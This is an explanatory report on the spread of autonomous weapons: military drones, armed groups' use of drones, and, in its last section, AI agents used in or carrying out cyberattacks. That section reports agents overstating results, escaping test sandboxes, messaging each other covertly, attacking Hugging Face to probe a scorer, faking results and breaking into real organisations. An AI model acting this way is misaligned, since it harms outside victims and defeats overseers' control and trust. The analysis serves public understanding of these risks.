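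In Sudan, both the army and the rival Rapid Support Forces have attacked with drones, including loitering munitions. This proves that such weapons have spread to a poor country in a civil war, but not that any of them selected its own target. Iran's Shahed-136, which is called a kamikaze or suicide drone in many accounts of fighting in the Gulf, normally flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. It is closer to a slow, cheap cruise missile than to the drones at Zaporizhzhia. But Russia builds its own versions, and Ukrainian intelligence says it has found Nvidia modules in one.

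### Counting the states

There is no agreed list of states with autonomous weapons, because governments disagree about which weapons count. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes the disagreement partly to governments' interest in keeping certain weapons outside any future rules. The list would be short if it included only weapons whose functions all run on AI, but it would cover most states with a serious navy if it included every automatic ship's gun.

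Drones are easier to count than autonomous weapons. Dan Gettinger's *Drone Databook* (2019) lists 95 countries with military drones, up from about 60 in 2010. Most of those aircraft carried cameras, not missiles. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that 18 countries had obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of them from China. Both counts predate the war in Ukraine and cover drones that people pilot, so they measure how many states had aircraft to which somebody might later add targeting software.

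The programmes that attract the most attention are at very different stages, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| State | System | What the software does | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany fighters | Flies the jet and carries out a fighter pilot's tactical instructions | The air force reports the flights and calls the aircraft semi-autonomous |
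| China | Swarm of more than 200 drones under one soldier | Plans new flight paths when jammed | State television only, and the claim concerns navigation |
| Russia | Molniya, V2U, a Shahed variant and the S-71M cruise missile | Recognises targets, at least in some Molniyas | Ukrainian officials' findings; a computer in the wreckage doesn't prove target selection |
| Israel | Harpy | Finds and attacks radars | Well documented |
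| Turkey | Kargu-2 | Recognises vehicles and people | The manufacturer's advertising; autonomous use in combat unproven |

The American jets are the most expensive of the new weapons. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two competing designs into production, and it wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at about $30 million each. The price of one jet would buy around 120,000 Jetson minicomputers at retail. The air force keeps the software separate from the aircraft, so an update could give the jets new tactics or a new degree of autonomy. One of the jets has switched between two companies' programs in mid-flight.

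Money hasn't always produced quick results. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, but Project Ploughshares cites reports that it delivered hundreds. In the autumn of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials were still working out its basic form.

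China has worked on a drone mothership, the Jiu Tian, that could carry 100 smaller drones. According to Hiebert, researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests since 2022 and found that it was developing prototypes of AI that would identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These requests show what the military wants, and perhaps what it will have in some years.

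### From Directive 3000.09 to the January 2026 memo

The United States has the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that requirement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some systems, such as those that defend ships and bases. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but it slows their introduction and makes named people answerable for them.

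In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up the military's adoption of AI. Hiebert quotes its instruction to remove "bureaucratic barriers" aggressively and says Hegseth foresees AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An agent wouldn't necessarily decide to fire, since the kill chain also includes many clerical and analytical steps. But review under Directive 3000.09 is a barrier in the plain sense of the word, so officials might find it hard to follow both documents.

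In April the Pentagon revised its guide to choosing targets but didn't publish the new version. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter contrasts today's practice, in which people initiate actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. The guide says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That can be true only if "AI" excludes older automation, because a Phalanx in automatic mode does both.

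The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. President Trump signed it on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. A weapon that misidentifies its target could hit an American convoy as easily as a bus, so even officials who care only about their own side have a reason to keep the tests.

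Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that better definitions won't be enough and that engineers should build human control into the weapons. This would address a weakness in any directive, because an officer under pressure can waive a rule much more easily than a mechanic can add a connection the weapon was built without. Software controls give less protection if the next update can remove them.

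### Who adopts a new weapon?

Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped to revise Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It says that how weapons spread depends on how much money and organisational change they require. The money required depends partly on the price of each weapon and whether civilian companies already make the technology. An army that defines its main job narrowly, rarely experiments and has a long-established hierarchy will find it harder to adopt a weapon that requires new units, training and careers.

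Aircraft carriers were expensive and hard to organise, so very few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, but groups had to recruit and manage people in a new way. Horowitz found that older groups with established methods, such as the Basque separatists of ETA, tended not to adopt it, while younger groups did.

Terminal guidance is cheap and requires little change in how a unit works. The module bolts on to the same drone, the pilot keeps the same job, and the unit needs a bit of extra training. The theory therefore predicts that terminal guidance will spread quickly to any army that already flies small drones, as it has in Ukraine and Russia.

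Drones that hunt for targets on their own use hardware that is nearly as cheap, but an army that wants to use them carefully has far more to organise. It has to collect pictures of enemy equipment, retrain the software when the enemy changes its camouflage, test the result, keep its own troops and civilians out of the search area, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. According to Horowitz's theory, such drones should spread more slowly, and armies already at war should adopt them first because they experiment constantly. Uncrewed jets require a lot of money and an air force whose leaders, many of them former pilots, will accept them, and few countries will have both soon.

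However, an army that doesn't care whom it kills can skip most of the organisational work, because it doesn't need lengthy tests or a search area free of civilians. The most careful armies could therefore be the last to adopt hunting drones, which would reverse the usual pattern. Ukraine appears to have had the means to use them in 2024 and stopped. If the Zaporizhzhia evidence is sound, Russia tested its drones over a city.

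The theory is better at explaining who can adopt a weapon than who will choose to. China's leaders have removed more than half of their top officers since 2022, and the Georgetown researchers suggest that distrust of the officer corps is part of the reason the military is automating so much. If so, an organisational weakness is driving adoption instead of blocking it. Horowitz also recognised that states can turn to allies when they can't adopt an innovation themselves. Libya's government had neither a drone industry nor an experienced drone force in 2020, but Turkey brought in the weapons and helped its forces use them. The trade in drones makes this kind of help much easier to get than it was with aircraft carriers.

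### The military case for autonomy

Ukraine's commanders have urgent reasons to want machines that need fewer people. One brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, according to The Cipher Brief. Many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorised soldiers, and a wounded soldier may wait one to three days for evacuation. A drone that finds its own targets doesn't need a pilot within reach of Russian weapons. It also doesn't depend on a radio link, which can fail or reveal where the crew is hiding.

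Some of the protection that armed robots give soldiers comes from remote control and doesn't require the robots to choose whom to shoot. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held positions at the front for 45 days while operators controlled them from safer places, though people came forward every 48 hours to reload them. Ukraine's near-term plan is for pilots to fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them too, but depends on a reliable connection.

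Speed is a harder problem to solve with a distant pilot. An operator who faces more targets than anyone could review will either miss some or approve them without looking. The Cipher Brief argues that human control can continue in name after the conditions that made it meaningful are gone. One might conclude that the army should stop pretending people are in control and let the software decide, or that it should launch fewer attacks at once. The case for letting software decide is good against a volley of incoming missiles, because a delay would kill people and there are few bystanders in the sky. It is much less persuasive for an attack on a parked lorry, because an operator usually has time to check the target again.

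Some supporters go further and claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from making attacks that break the law of war. Soldiers may fire out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, none of which affect a machine. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, noted in 2013 that on this view robots should be compared with how human soldiers actually behave, which is often not very well. He added that if robots did better, armies might even have a duty to use them.

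In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu asks why a drone that picks out soldiers and sets off a small charge should be less humane than long-range artillery that hits a whole area. He also argues that a commander could lawfully use such a drone without supervising each attack by restricting it to places where civilians are unlikely to be. The comparison is fair when artillery is the alternative, but many armies now also have piloted drones with terminal guidance, which carry the same small charge while a person chooses the target.

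A precise weapon can still misidentify its target. It may strike within a metre of its aiming point and kill a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his land. Nasu acknowledges this problem, and thinks software may find it even harder to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded. He warns that sending out a drone known to be incapable of sparing them could amount to an order to take no prisoners, which is a war crime. This concern is a practical one, because the Kargu-2 reportedly hunted troops who were already retreating. Kallenborn adds that image-recognition software is brittle, and cites a study in which changing one pixel changed the software's answer.

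Autonomous weapons could be more accurate per attack and still cause more deaths. Suppose piloted drones hit the wrong target in four of every 100 attacks, and autonomous drones in two. If the army no longer needs pilots and launches 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of wrong targets rises from four to six. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead armies to stop using humans to choose targets altogether, and low cost is one of those incentives.

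Combat records could show whether the claim of greater precision is true, but only if they included the attacks that went wrong, what the drone recorded and what was really there. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with no data link may leave no operator logs or video. After the Ukrainian test, nobody could replay the attacks to see whether the software had responded late, misidentified a target or failed to recognize that a man had his hands up.

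## Can armed groups, terrorists and criminals get them?

Armed groups and criminals have had armed drones for about ten years, but we can't tell from counts of drone attacks who has drones that select their own targets.

Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions during the battle for Mosul in Iraq, according to European Security & Defence (2025). In one 24-hour period in 2016, it launched over 70 drones, many of them armed, and almost halted the Iraqi army's advance. The head of US Special Operations Command at the time said the group had tactical superiority in the air over the city. *Do not try this at home!* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes Islamic State as one of the first terrorist groups to buy and develop drones on an industrial scale.

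*Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, puts the number of non-state actors known to have drones at more than 65, though some may use them only to watch the enemy. It is less clear where most of the attacks happen. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts over 90% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. But *The war from the sky* (2025), from the conflict-data organisation ACLED, reports more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in Myanmar alone. If those were less than 10% of the total, armed groups would have carried out over 21,000 attacks worldwide. The 90% figure may come from older data or a different way of counting.

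### Myanmar's home-made air force

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters. Many young people then joined new armed groups, which had few guns and sometimes almost no ammunition. They faced an army of 350,000 with jets and artillery.

*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a UNIDIR study by Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), ranks Myanmar among the countries where such groups use drones most. It attributes the rapid spread partly to commercial components, openly available knowledge, decentralised networks for sharing it, and improvised production.

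The components came largely from China. In *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, Arnold (2026) writes that the new groups started with Chinese agricultural drones, mostly six-rotor models that people in Myanmar already knew how to fly. Fighters also bought smaller drones online, mostly from the Chinese company DJI, and brought them over the border from Thailand or China. They attached small bombs and better cameras, and later used commercial parts to build their own drones that could fly further and carry more.

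Recruits learned from online videos and downloaded manuals. Some groups then specialised. Shar Htoo Waw became a centre for training and materials, while Federal Wings and Cloud Wings flew drones alongside Karen forces near the Thai border. According to UNIDIR, young, tech-savvy recruits have run most of these weapons programmes and built fixed-wing drones called Liberators after studying Ukrainian tactics.

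An opinion piece for NDTV describes one of the workshops, where a network engineer known as "3D" upgraded the 3D printers of a Karenni force in eastern Myanmar. The force used them to make drones and stabilisers for mortar bombs. One fixed-wing drone, which cost about $5,000, had a printed frame, but the force relied on smugglers to bring the other components from Thailand.

Drones let the groups attack checkpoints and bases that they could hardly have damaged with rifles and roadside bombs. In Operation 1027, an offensive that began in late 2023, three long-established ethnic armies used large numbers of drones and captured much of northern Shan State. Arnold gives the drones only part of the credit, because these three armies were among the best armed in the country, and many newer groups that had drones still lacked the ammunition to take a fortified town. According to DW's *Myanmar's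 armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, the newer groups' skill with drones helped them win the respect and cooperation of the older ethnic armies.

The figure of 2,100 is an undercount of the resistance's strikes, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a ground battle as part of the battle.

The groups lost much of their advantage once the army installed jammers with a range of up to 1,000 metres in almost all of its major bases. These jammers block four frequency channels, while most of the groups' drones use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones and went back to fighting on the ground. Jamming can also endanger bystanders. In November 2023 a jammed drone carrying a bomb crashed into a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk.

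Parts became scarcer too. The army asked China in 2024 to stop exports of drone components to the resistance, and China closed some of its border crossings. The price of an agricultural drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by 2025, partly because of inflation and a weaker currency.

The army also learned from its opponents, building drones that closely resembled theirs, and got training from China and Russia. By mid-2025 it had carried out more than 570 drone strikes, killing at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* recorded 55 drone strike events in the first eight weeks of 2026, 40 of them by the army. The resistance had started several years earlier, but the army had more money and, unlike the resistance, could buy from other states.

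### Insurgents in Africa

*Drones*, from the African security institute ISS, lists nine countries where armed groups have acquired drones: Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Mozambique, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reports that Islamic State West Africa Province has also struck in Cameroon, Niger and Chad, which brings the total to twelve.

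ISS calls the groups' drones military-grade, but ADF Magazine, which covers African security, says groups bring commercial drones across poorly guarded borders and follow online instructions to turn them into weapons. The magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and the FLA, a separatist movement in northern Mali, carried out more than half of them.

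That is about five attacks a month across Africa, while Myanmar's resistance averaged nearly 50 strike events a month between December 2021 and mid-2025. The African groups are at an earlier stage. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism, says they have moved from gathering intelligence with drones to attacking with them. He compares their use of increasingly accessible drones with that of groups in Iraq and Syria a decade ago.

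Armed groups also teach each other. UNIDIR considers know-how a more important cause of home-made weapons than hardware, and reports that Islamic State's branches in the Middle East passed drone expertise to its West African branch.

A state that arms one group may therefore end up helping others, whether or not it approves. Iran backs the Houthis in Yemen, who are among the best-known non-state users of drones. The Houthis passed technology and knowledge to al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, despite their opposing ideologies. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and the Somali branch of Islamic State are also working with the Houthis, though mostly on reconnaissance drones so far.

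### Rebels and cartels in Latin America

Drone attacks have grown fastest in Colombia. ACLED counted one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 for the same years. The ministry's 2025 figure is more than twice ACLED's, so at least one count is unreliable, but both rose steeply. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Most attacks targeted police, soldiers and rival groups, but those that affected civilians also rose sharply.

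In Mexico, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a unit of drone operators that watches and attacks rival gangs. *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025), by the security consultancy Solace Global, cites Mexican media reports that the authorities dismantle up to eight explosive drones a day in Michoacán. Eight is the highest daily count, and it covers drones the authorities found, not attacks.

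Criminals also use drones for nonviolent tasks, such as watching a border before they smuggle something across it. A cartel usually wants to control a town or a route and keep making money, so it has little reason to commit a massacre that would bring in the army.

### Has any group used a drone that selects its own targets?

Apart from landmines, which Myanmar's resistance makes for itself, no autonomous weapon has been confirmed in the attacks described above. In Myanmar, the army's success with jammers is evidence that people were piloting most of the resistance's drones, because these jammers cut the link between a drone and its operator. Elsewhere, there is often too little public evidence to show how a drone found its target, so an isolated autonomous attack could have gone unnoticed.

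Russell suggested in 2022 that armed groups could already buy autonomous weapons. He wrote that Turkish Kargu drones had gone to non-state actors and been used in Libya. Some of the forces that reportedly used them were militias, but they fought for the UN-backed government. A UN panel never established that the drones chose their own targets.

ACLED writes that the kamikaze drones of Myanmar's army hover, identify targets and "launch their own attacks". This could equally describe an autonomous drone or one whose pilot watches through its camera and then steers it into the target. Even if the drones are autonomous, they belong to a state, not an armed group.

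The most credible reports of autonomous attacks on people, from Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test, also involve states. According to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), UN human rights chief Volker Türk said in September 2026 that reports of the Russian attack had "horrified" him.

Two months later, Türk warned that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, as Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026) reports. He argued partly from human rights law. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes him as saying that states must protect their people's right to life by reducing the spread of potentially lethal weapons "for unauthorized use". He thought the most effective way to do this was to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The International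 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further, saying that autonomous weapons will proliferate and that armed groups and criminals will be among those who use them illegally.

These are forecasts, and neither statement identifies a group that has such a weapon. The best argument for them is how quickly armed groups adopted piloted drones. Myanmar's resistance carried out its first reported drone attack ten months after the coup. But building and testing software that finds soldiers on its own takes more skill than flying an agricultural drone, which a group could learn from a video.

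### How autonomy could reach them

A state that gives an armed group drones and training could also give it the software to make the drones autonomous. Iran's Quds Force, for example, has reportedly trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use. A state might hesitate to share the software, because it can advise or threaten the operator of a piloted drone, and an autonomous drone has no operator to influence. But a state that wants to deny involvement might like a weapon built from parts that anyone can buy.

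An insurgent group that found an unexploded drone with unencrypted code, like those at Zaporizhzhia, might also be able to copy the software onto another machine if it had a good programmer. The copy would recognise only the objects on the original list, which might be of little use in another war, and the group would need new training images to change the list. Armies could make this much harder by encrypting their drones.

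Returning fighters are a more flexible source because they can adapt what they know. UNIDIR reports that some Latin American cartel members have travelled to Ukraine to train and bring expertise home. Terminal guidance is common at the front there, so they may well learn to use it. Directive 3000.09 and similar rules do not apply to a fighter who has taken that knowledge home to Mexico.

The last route is commercial software, which already lets civilian drones follow people and avoid obstacles. This route probably takes the least planning, because a group doesn't need a foreign patron or a captured weapon. A group that bought a guidance module would at first get only terminal guidance, and a person would still choose each target. A programmer would then have to add software that lets the drone select targets itself.

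### Why would an attacker want autonomy?

A group can launch more autonomous drones than it has pilots, which is why Russell fears swarms. But somebody still has to prepare each drone. Suppose a group of ten wants to launch 300 drones, and two people need ten minutes to fit the explosive, check the battery and set each one out. The preparation would take 100 hours of work, or ten hours for the whole group, during which they would have to hide a field full of armed drones. At the 2025 price of agricultural drones in Myanmar, the drones alone would cost almost $1.9 million. So even with enough pilots, the group would still be limited by money, explosives and places to hide.

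Jamming gives groups a better reason to want autonomy. The Sagaing group that lost seven drones could have used ones able to finish an attack without a radio link. Terminal guidance would help, but perhaps not enough. Ukraine's defence ministry asked manufacturers for guidance that locks on from at least 500 metres, while the Myanmar army's jammers reach up to 1,000 metres. A drone that lost its link at the edge of that range might still have to fly 500 metres on its own before it could lock on.

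Fibre-optic drones, which Horsey and colleagues mention among the recent innovations by Myanmar's fighters, are a simpler answer to jamming. They unwind a thin cable as they fly, and the pilot's commands travel through it, so a radio jammer can't block them. The cable can snag and it limits the drone's range, but the group needs no target-recognition software. For a fixed target such as a fuel depot, a group can also program the coordinates in advance. Groups can therefore respond to jamming in several ways, and autonomous targeting is the hardest.

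Anonymity matters more to an assassin than to an army. An autonomous drone has no radio link to trace, but the gain is limited because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone can already sit several kilometres away and leave as soon as it explodes. Investigators can also trace an attacker through purchases, explosives, phones and security cameras. A bomb with a timer gives its maker plenty of time to leave and requires no software.

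Many groups would also lose useful footage if they gave up the video link. Arnold explains that videos of drone attacks helped Myanmar's resistance raise money, attract imitators and keep up public morale. A group could send a piloted drone afterwards to look at the results, as the Ukrainian unit did after its test, but it would then need a pilot and a radio link again.

Some armed groups also have reason to avoid mistakes. A resistance movement that depends on villagers for food and shelter can't risk using a drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier. A terrorist who doesn't care whom he kills in a crowd doesn't have this problem, but he also has simpler weapons. A gunman can chase people who run indoors, and a lorry attack requires no targeting software.

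A gun attack or a suicide bombing requires somebody willing to die or go to prison. Autonomous weapons are therefore most attractive to a group that has money and technical skill but few such people. Some criminal organisations and perhaps a small, wealthy cult fit that description better than most insurgent armies, which usually have more volunteers than engineers.

### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

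The best-known depiction of a mass attack is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released in November 2017. In the film, a company executive presents a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He says $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and murder politicians and student activists.

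Paul Scharre replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* a month later. He argued that the plot depends on four assumptions, which he considered questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them will work, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise a large coordinated attack. He accepted that terrorists could build crude autonomous weapons, and doubted that a treaty would stop them. Russell and three co-authors answered in the same magazine that the danger was the number of weapons, because a few people could launch thousands if the weapons needed no operators.

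Several groups have since tried coordinated attacks, though with piloted or pre-programmed drones as far as anyone has established.

| Attack | Drones | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian bases in Syria, January 2018 | 13 | Russia said it stopped them all |
| Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital, April 2024 | Up to 29 | The attackers claimed a fire at an airbase and two soldiers killed; the army said it shot down seven drones |
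| Military sites in Meiktila, Myanmar, November 2024 | 24 | Two aircraft and two weapons factories damaged |
| Niamey airport, Niger, January 2026 | Nearly a dozen | Supported an assault on the airport by Islamic State's Sahel branch |

The Naypyidaw figure comes from Chen's *Myanmar Rebels Send Attack UAS To Capital*. Islamic State flew more drones in Mosul, 70 in all, but it did so over the course of a day and not all of them were armed.

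Scharre's doubts about organisation look sound so far. The Meiktila attack took nearly a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones in the trials and the operation, although they had years of practice and a large movement behind them. Software that flew the drones would have reduced some of the piloting, but the groups would still have had to find parts and launch sites. None of these attacks came close to the death toll in the film. But they mainly targeted military sites, so they are weaker evidence of what a similar number of drones could do in an unguarded crowd.

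Russell was closer to the truth about production. Ukraine now buys small lethal drones by the million, a scale that was easy to doubt in 2017. Most of these drones need a pilot, and armies use them against soldiers and vehicles rather than whole populations. But the factories, cheap parts and trained workers now exist, so an army that wanted smaller, autonomous versions would have much less to invent.

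The film also gave military manufacturers a larger role than they have had in practice. Armed groups in Myanmar, Colombia and the Sahel have relied heavily on civilian drones, so securing arms factories would not have stopped them. The remaining assumption is about defences, which will matter more if groups begin to use drones that jammers can't stop.

A much smaller version of the film's attack is easier to imagine, with perhaps a dozen home-made drones attacking anyone in a public square. Several groups could already attempt this with piloted drones. If a small group carried out a raid with hundreds of drones and only a few pilots, that would be much stronger evidence for Russell's fear of swarms.

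## Are hostile AI systems spreading through computer networks?

A software attack needs no explosives, launch site or smuggler, and copying a program costs almost nothing. Most of the limits that have kept drone attacks small therefore do not apply to AI agents that break into computers. In some recent attacks people told the AI to do harm, while in others agents did harm during a test that nobody had ordered them to do.

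### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its Claude models to spy on companies and governments. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributes the spying to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says the Chinese state sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful". If a handful means five, the attacks failed against about 25 of them.

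Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators chose the targets and told Claude the work was defensive testing for security firms. They also approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

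Ten minutes is enough time for people to make the most important decisions. People picked the organisations to attack, so Claude was more like a drone with terminal guidance than one that hunts for its own targets, although it had a lot of freedom once it was inside a network. It also overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

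Anthropic is the only source for this account. It could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, and thousands of requests, several per second, are good evidence that a program rather than a person was running the attack. But the report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Anthropic also has mixed interests, since the story embarrasses the company but advertises how capable its product is.

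### Spies and thieves in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals.

One of these groups, GTG-20006, appears to be Russian and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents prepared fraudulent emails, organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and rewrote the group's malware when security products recognised it. People directed the intrusions and adjusted the agents' instructions. The stolen data included the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Arms companies that want to keep such software secret therefore also have to guard against theft.

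Outside sources partly support this case. Microsoft reported in July 2026 on one of the group's ways of stealing data, and Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. But the evidence of what the AI did comes from Anthropic.

Criminals have used Claude in much the same way. Anthropic describes several operators it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. People chose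 the victims, reviewed what the agents had stolen and made the demands.

We can't tell from these cases how common such crimes are, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones. It also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate AI, not by their technical skill. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it leaves out criminals who use other companies' models. A rise in bans could also mean either more crime or better detection.

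Police evidence is more independent but less detailed. Europol, the EU's police agency, reports in its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) that cybercriminals are rapidly adopting AI to increase the speed, efficiency and scope of their crimes. It names AI as one of three things expanding cybercrime, along with encryption and proxies, which hide a user's location. The assessment analyses developments in 2025 (Riehle, 2026), so it covers too early a period to confirm most of what Anthropic describes.

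### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of practice software and bring back a secret code called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

The agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

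OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents later gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject flags they hadn't found in the intended way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an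 agent had found its flag, so the attack gained the agents no points.

Fortune (2026) gave a different motive in July, reporting that the models were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August summary still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. METR's explanation accounts better for the agents who carried on after getting their flags. METR also examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, though such reasoning can be misleading. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation for Redwood Research, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining. Some agents did want solutions, or passwords that the whole group could use.

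Once the attack began, it spread quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours soon joined in. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. This is a small example of what Hendrycks fears, that machines will cooperate with each other at our expense. OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated because it had trained models to work in teams, so natural selection isn't needed to explain it.

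People also made mistakes. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI didn't discover its role in the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

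METR's investigation had limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't question the model responsible for most of the attack, and left much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results, apparently only as small trials, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But Hugging Face also published its own account of the break-in, so this attack is much better documented than GTG-1002's.

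### Two more sets of breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left a connection open.

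The model Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it over about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often Claude would misbehave if it came across a real company, because in most of the runs it presumably never came across one.

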